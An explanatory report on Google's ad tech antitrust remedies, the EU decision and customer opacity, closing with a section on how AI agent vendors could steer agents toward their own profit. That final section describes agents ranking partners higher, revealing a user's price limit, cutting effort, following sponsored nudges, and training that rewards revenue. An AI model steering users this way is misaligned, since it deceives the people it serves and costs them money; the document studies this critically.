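The Justice Department and 17 states asked Brinkema for three structural remedies. Google would have to sell AdX and release DFP's "final auction logic", the code that decides which ad wins, as open-source software. If competition still did not recover, Google would also have to sell the rest of DFP.

The plaintiffs' main argument was that Google's incentives would outlast any set of rules. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2025) lists ways Google could favour AdX again without repeating anything the court had banned. Google could delay rivals' bids slightly, give them less useful data about each visitor, charge more for routes that bypassed its own tools, or send fewer bids to rival auctions. Google's own economist discussed fifteen such methods at trial and accepted that there might be more. One publisher's witness did not expect Google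 to defy the court, but feared that it would follow the wording of an order and ignore its purpose.

The plaintiffs also pointed to Google's record. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle US charges that it had violated an earlier privacy settlement. In 2024 the French competition authority fined it €250 million for failing to keep binding commitments. The plaintiffs estimated that Google's EU antitrust fines, which totaled more than €8 billion, equaled about a month of its parent company's profits.

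They also argue that the monopoly could survive even if Google obeys every rule. A publisher has to spend money and effort to change ad servers, and a rival has to invest before it can compete. Both will hold back if they suspect that Google may find a new way to favour itself.

Google (2025) replied that a court cannot break up a company just because others distrust it, and that the plaintiffs had to show that milder measures would fail. It argued that courts had ordered sales where companies had merged or conspired, but never in a case that was essentially about tying. In tying cases, Google said, the usual remedy was to make the company offer the product separately on fair terms. It added that a company selling two related products always has some incentive to tie them, so if a lingering incentive were enough to justify a forced sale, every tying case would end in one.

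Google also offered to give a monitor access to its data, technology and employees, and pointed to the private suits against it, which seek billions of dollars, as another reason it would avoid misconduct. It warned that a sale could damage a system that handles 55 million bid requests per second, and that small publishers would suffer most if the system failed.

The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same witnesses. Google said all the plaintiffs' fact witnesses agreed that its proposed rules would restore competition if it followed them. The department said every industry witness except one thought that rules alone would not be enough. The exception was the head of wikiHow, which received 10 to 15% of its revenue from a licensing deal with Google. Both accounts can be true, because a witness can approve of a rule and doubt that anyone will be able to enforce it. When Brinkema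 questioned the plaintiffs' lead economist, he also accepted that well-designed and well-enforced rules would make a sale unnecessary.

Much therefore depended on how much a monitor could see. The fifteen methods are strong evidence for the plaintiffs because they came up in testimony from Google's own expert. In Google's favour, a monitor who can question engineers and examine data can see far more than the publishers and advertisers who had dealt with Google before.

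On 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected all three structural proposals in a two-page order (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). The court released her 106-page opinion two weeks later. She wrote that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in TechSpot, *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*).

Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, sets out Judge Brinkema's reasons for not ordering a break-up and criticises most of them. Brinkema thought that a break-up would be too complex and that sharing data and opening Google's tools to rivals would achieve the same end. She accepted Google's argument about tying cases. She also held that courts do not impose structural remedies to ensure that a monopolist has no incentive to break the law again. This last point answers the plaintiffs' main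 argument, because under her reading of the law a conflict of interest is not enough to justify a structural remedy.

Brinkema also counted the lack of a committed buyer against the plaintiffs. Montoya objects that interested companies could hardly commit before examining the business. According to Digiday, Brinkema remarked during the trial that an obvious buyer such as Microsoft would face its own antitrust review.

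Speed was also a factor. AdExchanger reports that conduct rules could take effect sooner than a sale, which Google would have fought through years of appeals. This is a good reason to want rules quickly but a weaker reason to refuse a sale, because the plaintiffs had also asked for conduct rules to cover the period before a sale went through.

### What Google has to change

Brinkema's behavioral remedies are to last six years, though the plaintiffs had asked for fifteen. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee them. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the main changes for publishers are that AdX must send live bids to competing ad servers, and both AdX and DFP must work with Prebid, the open-source software behind most header bidding. A publisher could then leave DFP without losing access to Google Ads' advertisers, which would undo the tie.

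The most important change for advertisers is a rule against discriminatory bidding by Google Ads, a commitment Google offered during the remedies phase. Montoya explains that Google Ads will not be able to direct bids to Google's own AdX and DFP unless that serves the return an advertiser has asked for. It also may not build a private bidding channel to DFP.

Suppose a publisher offers the same impression through AdX and a rival exchange, and Google Ads values it at a CPM of $1.00. A rule of this kind would bar Google Ads from bidding $1.00 on AdX and $0.70 on the rival just because Google owns AdX. Google Ads could still bid less on the rival if the advertiser would get less for its money there, for example because of a higher fee. But Google's software estimates what the advertiser will get, so the monitor would have to check whether those estimates are biased towards AdX, which is much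 harder than comparing two bids.

A ban on discrimination protects exchanges more than it protects advertisers. A buying tool that kept too much of every client's money, whichever exchange it used, would treat all exchanges equally but still serve its clients badly. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare what the tool did with what the client wanted.

Google also agreed to disclose how its auctions work and to give customers and competitors more data. The plaintiffs wanted more than this: open-source code, which would have let outsiders read the rules that choose the winning ad. Instead, outsiders depend on the explanations and data that Google supplies, though the monitor can test these against the system itself. Google argued in its brief that data could show publishers how DFP reached its decisions without the risks of handing over the code.

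The remedies do not cover DV360, which is a significant gap because the department had accused Google of lowering DV360's bids on rival exchanges under Project Poirot. The limits of the liability ruling cannot fully explain the omission, since the remedies cover Google Ads even though the claim about its market failed. One relevant difference is that DV360 already bought heavily through other exchanges, while publishers had few ways to reach Google Ads' advertisers except through AdX. Opening up Google Ads therefore does more to break the tie, but it does not help DV360 customers find out why the tool bids less on some exchanges than on others.

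### The disputed judgment

Brinkema told the parties to work together to turn her opinion into a final judgment that spells out their obligations, and to mark any passage on which they disagreed. They filed a 41-page draft on 2 October 2026. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) describes the competing versions.

| Issue | Plaintiffs' version | Google's version |
|---|---|---|
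| Time to open AdX to rivals | 6 months | 12 months, and up to 24 for publishers outside the US |
| Enforcement | A separate section | Omits the section as unnecessary |
| Status of Google Ads | No special clause | States that the rules imply no finding of market power |

They also disagree about the monitor's authority and who may use Google's data. How these disagreements are resolved will determine how much the courtroom debate over trust still matters. A monitor who can demand records and test software may be able to find a hidden preference for AdX, but one who depends on Google's reports probably won't.

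Google's clause about Google Ads would not change how the tool bids. But it could help Google defend itself against lawsuits from advertisers, who could not easily cite the new rules as evidence that the court thought Google Ads had power over them.

Both sides agree that the judgment should apply only to open-web display advertising, and to Google Ads and Google Ad Manager, which now combines DFP and AdX. Brinkema expects Google to make the changes within 15 months. Under her opinion, the judgment will take effect 60 days after she enters it.

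She had not signed the draft by 6 October, and no signed judgment or appeal appears to have followed by early December 2026. The Justice Department left open the option to appeal after the court refused to order a sale, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Google has said it intends to challenge the finding that it broke the law.

### Compensation through private suits

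None of these rules compensate anyone for past losses. The government plaintiffs did not seek restitution, Montoya notes, so companies that want compensation have to sue themselves. The rival exchanges Magnite, OpenX and PubMatic have sued since the 2025 ruling, according to Digiday's *Everything you need to know about the closing stages*. Under US antitrust law, a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses.

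Rival exchanges and publishers can build on Brinkema's findings, because they cover the markets where those companies compete or buy. But advertisers who complain that Google Ads entered a second bid against them or kept savings it should have passed on have to prove most of their case from the beginning. They also have to show how much they lost, which is difficult without Google's records of each auction.

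### The European decision

The European Commission defined the markets differently and reached a different result on the buying side. In its decision of 5 September 2025 (*Google*, 2025), it treated "programmatic ad buying tools for the open web" as a separate market and found that Google dominated that market and had abused its position to favour AdX.

| Google's tools | US court | European Commission |
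|---|---|---|
| Ad server (DFP) | Illegal monopoly, tied to AdX | Google abused a dominant position to favour AdX |
| Exchange (AdX) | Illegal monopoly, tied to DFP | The service that Google favoured |
| Buying tools | Claim about Google Ads' market failed | Google abused a dominant position, through Google Ads and DV360, to favour AdX |

This is the clearest official finding that Google's buying tools served Google's interests when they placed customers' bids. But it is a finding about competition, so the Commission did not need to decide how much any advertiser had lost or whether Google owed its advertisers loyalty.

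Besides fining Google, the Commission ordered it to stop favouring AdX and to end its "inherent conflicts of interest" along the chain of ad tools. The second demand goes further than anything in the US remedies. Brinkema's rules let Google keep acting for buyers and sellers and running the auction between them, provided it treats rivals fairly. The conflict itself is hard to end while one company does all three.

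The Commission's preliminary view was that Google would have to sell part of its business to solve the problem. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this position with Brinkema's. The Commission still gave Google 60 days to propose a solution first. In November 2025 Google offered to change its products but not to sell any part of its business. It would let publishers set different minimum prices for different bidders and make its tools work more easily with other companies' tools. Those changes would give publishers more control, but Google would keep every role that created the conflict.

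Google had already objected to the Commission's procedure, partly because the French competition authority had decided a related case in 2021. Its planned challenge in the EU courts would not automatically suspend the decision, so the Commission can keep working on a remedy in the meantime.

By September 2026 the European Commission had not ordered a break-up. Euractiv's *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026) describes the US ruling as a new obstacle, and Kirkwood (2026), in *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*, asks whether a sale in Europe alone would be technically and legally possible. Brinkema's decision does not bind the Commission, which applies different law. But AdX serves publishers around the world, so selling the whole exchange would also change the US market, where Brinkema has just called a sale unnecessary. If Google sold only a European part, somebody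 would have to split a single system and keep both halves useful to advertisers who buy in several regions.

### The Texas-led case and deception

Texas and nine other states sued Google over its ad tools in December 2020, two years before the Justice Department did, and more states joined later. Their case includes antitrust claims much like the department's, as well as claims about what Google told its customers, brought under state laws against deceptive trade practices.

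The states allege, for example, that Google described AdX as a second-price auction while it secretly changed how the auction set prices. They also allege that Google encouraged advertisers to bid what an impression was worth to them, then used their past bids to set higher minimum prices.

Suppose an advertiser bids $5.00 per thousand impressions and the next bid is $2.00. In an ordinary second-price auction on AdX, the advertiser pays $2.01. If Google has learned from earlier auctions that this advertiser usually bids about $5.00, it can set a minimum of $4.00, and the advertiser pays $4.00. The advertiser pays an extra $1.99 because it followed the advice to bid honestly. Sellers in many auctions set minimums, and a publisher may well prefer the higher price, but the states object that Google let advertisers believe they were bidding under different rules.

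This comes closer to disloyalty than the antitrust claims do, because the wrong is in how Google treated someone who relied on it. The states do not have to define a market or measure Google's power in it to show that Google misled a customer, so a small company with many competitors could lose on the same grounds.

A buying tool can be disloyal to advertisers without deceiving them. Google could have avoided much of the first charge by clearly telling advertisers that past bids might raise future minimums. They would still have relied on a buying tool whose owner also ran the auction and profited from higher prices. A loyal tool would have bid lower in response to the pricing rule or warned its clients how much their honest bids were costing them.

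A report that Texas has settled this case for $1 billion is unconfirmed and may confuse it with a child safety case against Meta. Meta agreed to pay Texas that amount in August 2026, according to *Meta to pay Texas $1 billion in child safety case* (Klibanoff, 2026). Without a confirmed settlement or a verdict, the deception claims against Google remain allegations.

### Harm to competition and harm to a customer

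In an antitrust case, the court decides whether a company harmed competition. Betraying customers can be evidence of that harm, but it is not itself the offence. Google was open about its Unified Pricing Rules, but Judge Brinkema still counted them against it because they helped AdX at the expense of rival exchanges. Google Ads also allegedly entered a secret second bid against its own clients, which cost them money. The US court did not hold Google liable for this because the Justice Department failed to prove the market in which those clients were buying. A vendor could therefore steer all its users for its own profit without violating antitrust law if it had several strong competitors.

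## Why did advertisers and publishers not notice for years?

Many advertisers and publishers suspected something. But Google's customers mostly saw totals, such as a month's clicks or revenue, while Google was changing bids and fees in individual auctions. A customer could compare this month's total with last month's, but couldn't tell what either would have been if Google had bid differently.

### What a customer could see

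The table shows what Google's different customers could and could not see, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

| Customer | Could see | Could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Google Ads advertiser | Its maximum click price, spending and clicks | The tool's bid, the second bid, the cost of each impression and Google's fee on it |
| DV360 advertiser | Its campaign settings and general bidding limits | How far the tool had cut a particular bid |
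| Publisher using DFP | Its revenue and, until late 2019, many individual bids | Why a bid was low, or how Google had set its fee for that sale |

Paying by the click made the price of an impression especially hard to work out. Suppose an advertiser will pay up to $0.50 a click and gets two clicks per thousand impressions. The best bid from outside Google Ads is $0.43 per thousand impressions. If the tool enters one bid, it buys at that price, adds its 14% fee and charges the advertiser $0.25 a click. If it also enters another client's bid of $0.72 per thousand, the charge rises to $0.42 a click. The advertiser's account then shows clicks at $0.42 against a limit of $0.50, which looks like a discount, and if those clicks bring in enough sales, the advertiser has no reason to investigate.

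Publishers had a similar problem. Project Bernanke lowered some of the bids they received, but a bid can also be low because few advertisers want to reach a visitor, and publishers could not tell which was the cause.

### Why the average fee looked right

Suppose an advertiser spends $1,000 through Google Ads and AdX, and publishers receive $680. Google has kept 32%, the average the department says the company aimed for with each advertiser. It may have taken 32% of every purchase, or it may have taken 54% of the $500 spent on impressions that nobody else wanted and 10% of the $500 spent where it faced rivals. In the second case, publishers receive $230 and $450, which also adds up to $680.

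An auditor who checks only the totals gets 32% under either arrangement. But the second moves $110 from publishers with little competition for their space to publishers with more, and helps Google win auctions it might have lost. To detect this, the auditor would need the fee and the competing bids for each impression.

Even a full record of the bids might not have revealed Google's margins. According to the department, Google acknowledged internally that Google Ads could "tune margins in the backend", outside the auctions. The record would show what Google Ads had paid for an impression but not what Google then charged the advertiser.

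### Nothing to compare against

To prove that a second bid raised the price, an advertiser or publisher needed to know what the price would have been without it. Google could estimate this from the bids it had, but its customers had no similar auctions to compare against in which Google had behaved differently. Although about 1% of DV360 campaigns opted out of Project Poirot, an advertiser could hardly use them as a comparison without knowing what the program did.

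Each loss was also tiny. In the department's example of Poirot, the advertiser overpays by three cents per thousand impressions. At that rate, an advertiser buying ten million impressions would lose $300, which would not pay for much of an analyst's time. Google earned fees on billions of impressions, so it had good reason to study small differences.

Even a customer who kept careful records would have struggled to tell what caused a change in results, because Google changed its systems so often. In 2019 it introduced uniform price floors, moved AdX to first-price auctions and gave up the Last Look, all at about the same time. The department alleges that Google delayed giving up the Last Look until it had built a replacement, Smart Bidding, which predicted rivals' bids from years of auction data. Google had expected to lose 30% of Google Ads' revenue without the Last Look, but Smart Bidding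 made up the whole amount. A publisher that saw AdX do just as well afterwards could reasonably have concluded that the Last Look had never mattered much.

Rival exchanges had the same difficulty. One complained to Google that it was winning 6% less often during the launch of the new floors. The department says Google's staff attributed the drop to the floors and warned colleagues not to share this "extremely sensitive" information outside the company.

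Google also withdrew data that customers had been using. Until late 2019, eligible publishers could download a file of individual bids for each impression and see how AdX was competing with other exchanges. The department alleges that Google then altered the files so that publishers could no longer match its bids with header bids for the same impression. Google was changing the auction at the same time.

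When Google did explain a decision, customers could not easily test the explanation. In 2017 it blocked ordinary header bidding on pages in AMP, a fast-loading format for phones that Google's engineers largely controlled. Google said that header bidding slowed the pages down. According to the department, one of Google's engineers wrote that this explanation "really doesn't hold water", but publishers did not see that message until the government quoted it.

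### An attempt to follow the money

Some large advertisers tried to trace their spending. ISBA (2020), the trade body for British advertisers, hired the accounting firm PwC to find out how much of its members' money reached publishers. Fifteen advertisers, including Unilever, Tesco and British Airways, paid for the study and gave PwC access to their records. Twelve publishers, including the Guardian and the Telegraph, supplied their revenue data. PwC then tried to match the records for each ad impression from the advertiser to the publisher.

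The project took a year to set up and another to carry out. PwC sometimes needed approval from four separate parties for one set of data. Companies recorded dates, currencies and revenue in different formats, and some kept only totals. The project cost many times what the advertisers had put in. PwC could match 31 million, or 12%, of the 267 million impressions that the participating advertisers had bought from the participating publishers.

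For the matched impressions, publishers received 51% of the advertisers' spending on average. Agencies, buying tools, exchanges and other technology companies took 34% in fees that PwC could identify. PwC could not explain the remaining 15%. This unexplained share ranged from nothing to 86% across the routes the money took, but was between 2% and 23% for most of them.

The 15% is not proof of wrongdoing, because ISBA lists currency conversion, resale between intermediaries and gaps in the data as possible causes alongside hidden fees. The study did find that buying tools' fees averaged about 8% both in the contracts and in the data, but that this average hid differences, with individual advertisers paying more or less than their contracts stated. Later billing corrections may have removed some of those differences.

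The study included DV360 and Google's tools for publishers, but not Google Ads. Including Google Ads would probably not have exposed the second bid, because the extra money went to publishers and to AdX's fee, so the accounts would have balanced. Poirot would have been just as hard to find by tracing payments, because payment records don't show whether the same impression was available elsewhere for less. This method can uncover an undisclosed fee, but it can't show whether a buying tool chose well for its client.

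ISBA and PwC later repeated the study with 11 advertisers and 1.3 billion impressions, according to AdExchanger's *Ad Tech Is Actually Doing Better On Programmatic Transparency Per ISBA Report*. The second study took nine months instead of 18. PwC matched 58% of impressions, and the unexplained share fell to 3%, as LBBOnline's *ISBA’s Programmatic Study Finds Significant Increases in Match Rate* reports. Critics objected that the main companies still could not match 96% of impressions from end to end, according to Mi3. That figure must be based on a much larger total than PwC's 58%.

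Much of the improvement may come from better records, in which case part of the original 15% was never a hidden charge. Companies may also have changed their fees after the first study embarrassed them. Sam Tomlinson, who led the work, argues in PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?* that the most important point was how hard it had been to get usable data. The second study supports him, since the unexplained share shrank when access improved.

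### How the facts emerged

Publishers had "ruefully suspected for years" that Google was manipulating the prices in its auctions, according to AdExchanger's *More Details Revealed On Project Bernanke And Jedi Blue*. Some had evidence. Nicole Lesko, an executive at the publisher Meredith, described a comparison between header bidding and Open Bidding, Google's alternative. The same exchange paid more and won more often through Open Bidding, even after Meredith accounted for bids that arrived too late.

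This was a sensible test because it compared the same exchange through different routes. But exchanges also received more data through Open Bidding, as AdExchanger's *What Pubs And Ad Tech Really Think Of Google’s ‘Project Bernanke’* explains, so they may have been better able to judge what an impression was worth. Meredith could therefore show that Google's route produced different results, but not whether Google was favouring that route unfairly.

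Texas and other states sued Google in December 2020, but the public could read only a heavily redacted version of their complaint. Google responded publicly on 6 April 2021 but failed to black out several passages in the initial version of its filing. CPI's *Google’s “Project Bernanke,” Which Used Outsider Data To Boots Own Ads, Revealed* recounts that the Wall Street Journal saw that version and, on 10 April, reported the existence of Project Bernanke, which Google had launched in 2013.

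Google acknowledged in the filing that the details of Bernanke's operations "are not disclosed to publishers", according to ITPro's *Google secretly gamed its own ad system, lawsuit claims*. It denied having an unfair advantage and said its information was "comparable to data maintained by other buying tools".

This reply has some merit, since any buying tool learns from its past bids and a buyer's representative does not normally tell sellers how it decides what to offer. But the publishers were also Google's customers, and Google, unlike the owners of other buying tools, ran their ad server. The reply also leaves out the advertisers. According to CPI, the Journal reported that Google had not told outside advertisers about Bernanke either.

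The leak confirmed that the program existed without showing how it worked. Publishers learned that Bernanke had earned Google $230 million in 2013, but in interviews with AdExchanger, they and others in the industry could not say who had lost the money. If Google had used its data to bid less, publishers would have suffered most. If it had changed price floors, the main victims would have been rival exchanges and advertisers who did not use Google's tools.

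More details became public when a judge unsealed much of the states' complaint in October 2021 and an amended version came out in January 2022. AdExchanger described the practice alleged in the amended version as a sort of third-price auction, in which Google paid publishers based on a lower bid than they expected. Google replied that the complaint was "still full of inaccuracies". A year later, the Justice Department's complaint reproduced Google's chart of the actual bids, so outsiders could finally work through an example.

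Google could contest the evidence at the trial in September 2024. Judge Brinkema then adopted some of the allegations as findings in her ruling, but not those about double bidding or Bernanke's effects on advertisers.

Customers' suspicions were often sound, but most of the proof came from documents that governments had the legal power to demand. Without that power, customers could still object to a rule that Google had announced, such as the uniform price floors, or try an alternative, such as header bidding, but they could not respond in either way to the secret changes to bids and fees.

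Even regulators who could demand documents did not necessarily understand the problem in time. The Justice Department's antitrust division investigated Google's purchase of AdMeld in 2011 and allowed it, partly because publishers were using several ad platforms at once. The department now says its assumptions about the market proved wrong, largely because of what Google did afterwards.

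## How could a vendor steer an AI agent towards its own profit?

A vendor could steer an AI agent at almost any step between the user's request and the payment. If a hotel is less profitable for the vendor, the agent might never look at it, or might rank it too low, describe it without enthusiasm or stop bargaining too soon. This could happen without anyone at the company writing a rule for it, because training can produce the same behaviour by accident. The strength of the vendor's incentive to steer depends on how it makes its money.

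### How agents and assistants earn money

Vendors sell advertising and subscriptions. Some also charge shops a *checkout fee*, a share of each purchase a user completes inside the assistant. An *affiliate payment* is a similar fee that a shop pays to whoever sent the buyer to its own site. A vendor that is also a retailer earns a margin when the user buys its goods.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan see ads, but users on the Plus, Pro, business and education plans do not, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By October, the system had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December, the company's chief financial officer said that ad revenue had reached an annual rate of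 $3 billion after a Cyber Monday spike, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The rate before the holidays was $2 billion.

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and it places them below the answer with a label. It also uses separate services, models and code for ads and for answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how one model reads the conversation and nominates ads, an auction picks the winner and sets the price, and another model writes a neutral introduction.

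OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes a second-price auction that considers an ad's relevance as well as the bid. OpenAI does not give the formula there, but a simple version would multiply the two. A bid of $3 a click for an ad with a relevance score of 0.9 would then beat a bid of $5 for one with a score of 0.5. OpenAI says it aims to maximise "both advertiser and user value". That is a reasonable way to choose an ad, but an agent that chose a hotel this way would be disloyal, because the user has not agreed to trade their own benefit against the hotel's money.

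Checkout fees have had a less successful start. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let users buy from a merchant without leaving ChatGPT. The merchant paid a fee, which Mass Market Retailers' *OpenAI introduces 4% fee on e-commerce sales* puts at 4%. OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025). But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether each had enabled Instant Checkout. OpenAI said this improved the user's experience, according to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*. That may well be true, since buying in one place is convenient, but the practice also favored merchants that paid OpenAI.

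In March 2026 OpenAI decided to let merchants use their own checkouts, according to its *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). Its current help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, says product results are not ads and no longer lists Instant Checkout among the factors used to rank merchants. In November OpenAI returned to payments with a wallet that lets its agents, called dots, buy things with the user's approval. The wallet is available at first only to Pro subscribers in the United States (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). OpenAI is initially taking no cut of these purchases, according to a CNBC report cited in Owen's *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (2026).

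*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares what the main AI companies had published about advertising and commerce by May 2026. The table gives four of its examples.

| Assistant | Advertising or shopping | Stated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results | Ads above, below and, in some countries, inside the summary | Ads compete under Google's existing auction rules |
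| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, chosen using the whole conversation | Ads stay separate, and an "ad voice" explains their connection to the conversation |
| Perplexity | Product listings and purchases through Instant Buy | Software ranks the listings, and advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Anthropic's Claude | No ads | Advertisers cannot influence answers, and Claude makes no product placements the user did not ask for |

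These policies cover different things. Google's and Microsoft's, as Qiu and Mei summarise them, mainly concern where ads go and how the company selects them. Perplexity's rules out paid listings but would not by itself rule out a commission on completed purchases. Anthropic makes the broadest promise. *Claude is a space to think* says the company's revenue comes from subscriptions and business contracts, and that any dealings with shops should start with the user, not an advertiser. Qiu and Mei found no company that publicly described an auction for placing paid content in the text of an answer.

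Amazon has an unusually direct conflict of interest because it sells its own goods next to those of other merchants and also sells advertising. An Amazon assistant could therefore earn money from a retail margin, a merchant's fee or an ad. Critics have accused Amazon of favouring its own products or preferred merchants in search results, according to eWeek, but these accusations do not establish how its assistants rank products. Amazon's advertising business now extends to other companies' assistants, and since September 2026 its advertisers have been able to buy ads in ChatGPT (Hale, 2026, *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*).

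Affiliate payments are common on ordinary websites. Owen's article about ChatGPT Wallet, for example, has links to investment books on Amazon that may earn the site a commission. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI lists advertising, subscriptions, business products and fees from developers as its sources of income, but not affiliate payments. However, affiliate links would be easy to add to an agent's recommendations, and they would affect the agent's incentives in much the same way as a checkout fee.

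All these policies are the vendors' own descriptions of what they do, and even an accurate description can leave room for steering. Google's fee on AdX averaged 20%, as promised, but Google allegedly varied it from sale to sale. Similarly, a company could keep ads out of its answers and still rank merchants by whether they use its payment system.

### Where steering can enter

An agent usually begins by choosing which services to search, such as Expedia or Booking.com, and the user rarely sees that choice. Qiu and Mei point out that this early step can matter more than everything after it, because the agent cannot recommend an option it never receives. To calculate an option's chance of being recommended, they multiply three probabilities for each service: that the agent picks the service, that the service returns the option, and that the agent then recommends it. They then add up these products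 across all the services the agent might use.

Suppose only one travel service lists hotel A. The agent picks that service half the time, the service returns hotel A in 80% of searches, and the agent recommends the hotel in half of those cases. Hotel A's overall chance of being recommended is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%. If a rival service pays the vendor and the agent then picks hotel A's service only 10% of the time, that chance falls to 4%, even though the agent still compares the hotels it finds without bias.

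The European Commission found that Google Ads avoided competing ad exchanges and placed its bids mainly on AdX, Google's own exchange. An AI agent that mostly searched its vendor's own shop would limit shoppers' options in the same way.

Even without any payment, business relationships can also affect what an agent finds. OpenAI takes product data directly from some merchants and from the shop platform Shopify, and it says better data improves ranking and relevance, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*. OpenAI also says partnerships do not influence results. Even if both statements are true, a small shop with a poor data feed may rank below a large one with a good feed.

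The vendor can also steer by changing the order of the agent's list. This method is the closest to the paid boosts on travel sites, and it still matters when the user makes the final choice. According to OpenAI's shopping page, ChatGPT's first answer typically shows the price of the first merchant listed, which may not be the lowest. ChatGPT tries to point out the lowest known price once the user opens the product. A user who stops at the first answer could therefore pay more even without steering, so a higher price is weak evidence that somebody paid for the position.

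Descriptions are harder to check than rankings. ChatGPT can label a product "Budget-friendly" because reviewers often mention good value, even if cheaper products exist. A vendor could have its agent apply such labels more generously to products that earn the vendor money. The vendor could also influence which topics the agent emphasizes. In an example from Qiu and Mei, a user asks about tiredness and is told about vitamin deficiencies instead of lifestyle changes because a supplement maker paid for the emphasis. Every sentence in such an answer might be true, and the answer need not name a product. An agent can also steer users by suggesting what to do next. Perplexity once showed sponsored follow-up questions, though it has reportedly phased them out.

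The choice narrows again at checkout, because some shops cannot complete a sale through an agent. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout from November 2025, but that shoppers were roughly three times less likely to buy there than after clicking through to Walmart's site. Walmart then put its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, and purchases now go through Walmart's system. Retailers disagree about who should control checkout, according to *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (Axios, 2026), and Owen mentions that Amazon blocks agents. A shop may therefore be missing because it shut the agent out. But a vendor that decides which shops its wallet supports could favour those that pay.

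The vendor can also profit when the agent makes less effort. With a 4% fee, a $250 room earns the vendor $10. If the agent bargained the hotel down to $230, the user would save $20, but the vendor would lose 80 cents of its fee and pay for the extra computing time. Even a vendor funded by subscriptions has a reason to limit the agent's effort, because it pays for every extra search while the user keeps the savings. The user would find this very hard to notice, because a short search and a long one can end in the same confirmation message.

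An agent that negotiates knows the user's top price. Suppose a user will pay up to $250 for a room that the hotel would rent for $200. If the agent reveals the limit, the hotel can ask for $250, and the user loses $50. The vendor gains if it takes a percentage of the price, or if the hotel pays for the information. The agent could also reveal the limit by accident, by entering it into a price filter on the hotel's own site.

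Google's Last Look worked the same way, with buyer and seller reversed. The publisher's own ad server passed the best header bid to AdX, and so revealed the lowest price the publisher would accept.

The vendor can influence all these steps at once through training or through *standing instructions*, text that the model receives before the user's request. An instruction to "prefer our partners when they are suitable" might affect the search, the ranking and the wording. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when an instruction nudged them towards it. Stored memory could have a longer effect. If an agent records that a user "likes" a particular hotel chain, the note may shape bookings for years, and the user may come to believe it.

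### A simple model of a steered booking

Suppose an agent gives each hotel a score and books the one with the highest:

score = value to the user + w × commission

The value to the user is what the stay is worth to them minus its price. The weight *w* measures how much the agent's choices favour the vendor. If *w* is 0, the agent ignores commissions, and if *w* is 1, a dollar for the vendor counts as much as a dollar for the user.

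Hotel A is worth $40 to the user and pays the vendor $2. Hotel B is worth $36 and pays $14.

| w | Score of hotel A | Score of hotel B | Agent books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.00 | 36.00 | A |
| 0.25 | 40.50 | 39.50 | A |
| 0.50 | 41.00 | 43.00 | B |
| 1 | 42.00 | 50.00 | B |

The scores are equal when 40 + 2w = 36 + 14w, which gives w = 1/3. When w is above 1/3, the agent books hotel B, so the user loses $4 and the vendor gains $12.

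More generally, the agent switches to the hotel with the higher commission when w exceeds the difference in value to the user divided by the difference in commission. The user's loss on any one booking therefore cannot exceed w times the gap in commissions. If w is 0.1, a $12 gap can cost the user at most $1.20. A loss that small can look harmless and gives no single user much reason to complain, but the losses add up. If the agent switches a million such bookings and users lose an average of 60 cents on each, they lose $600,000 in total, while the vendor gains $12 million.

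A defender of commissions could argue that hotel B is the better choice overall because the vendor gains more than the user loses. The vendor could refund the user $5, which would leave the user $1 better off than with hotel A and the vendor $7 better off. That would be a fair bargain if the agent disclosed the payment and let the user decide. Without the refund, the vendor gains at the user's expense. The hotel may also have raised its price to cover the $14, in which case some of the vendor's gain came from the user.

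A large m in Inderst and Ottaviani's formula, the adviser's loss from a bad match, corresponds to a small w here.

A vendor can also steer the agent with w set to zero. If hotel A isn't on the list, the agent books hotel B. It also books hotel B if it overestimates that hotel's value by more than $4, perhaps because the vendor supplied flattering data about its partners. In both cases, the vendor could truthfully tell an auditor that commissions play no part in the ranking formula.

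### Steering that nobody planned

Training can produce a value for w without engineers choosing one. Suppose a vendor trains its agent by rewarding conversations that bring in revenue. Users accept hotel A 90% of the time when the agent recommends it, and hotel B 80% of the time. Recommending hotel A earns the vendor $1.80 on average, and recommending hotel B earns $11.20. Training strengthens whatever earned the larger reward, so the agent learns to recommend hotel B, even if the engineers never looked at the commissions.

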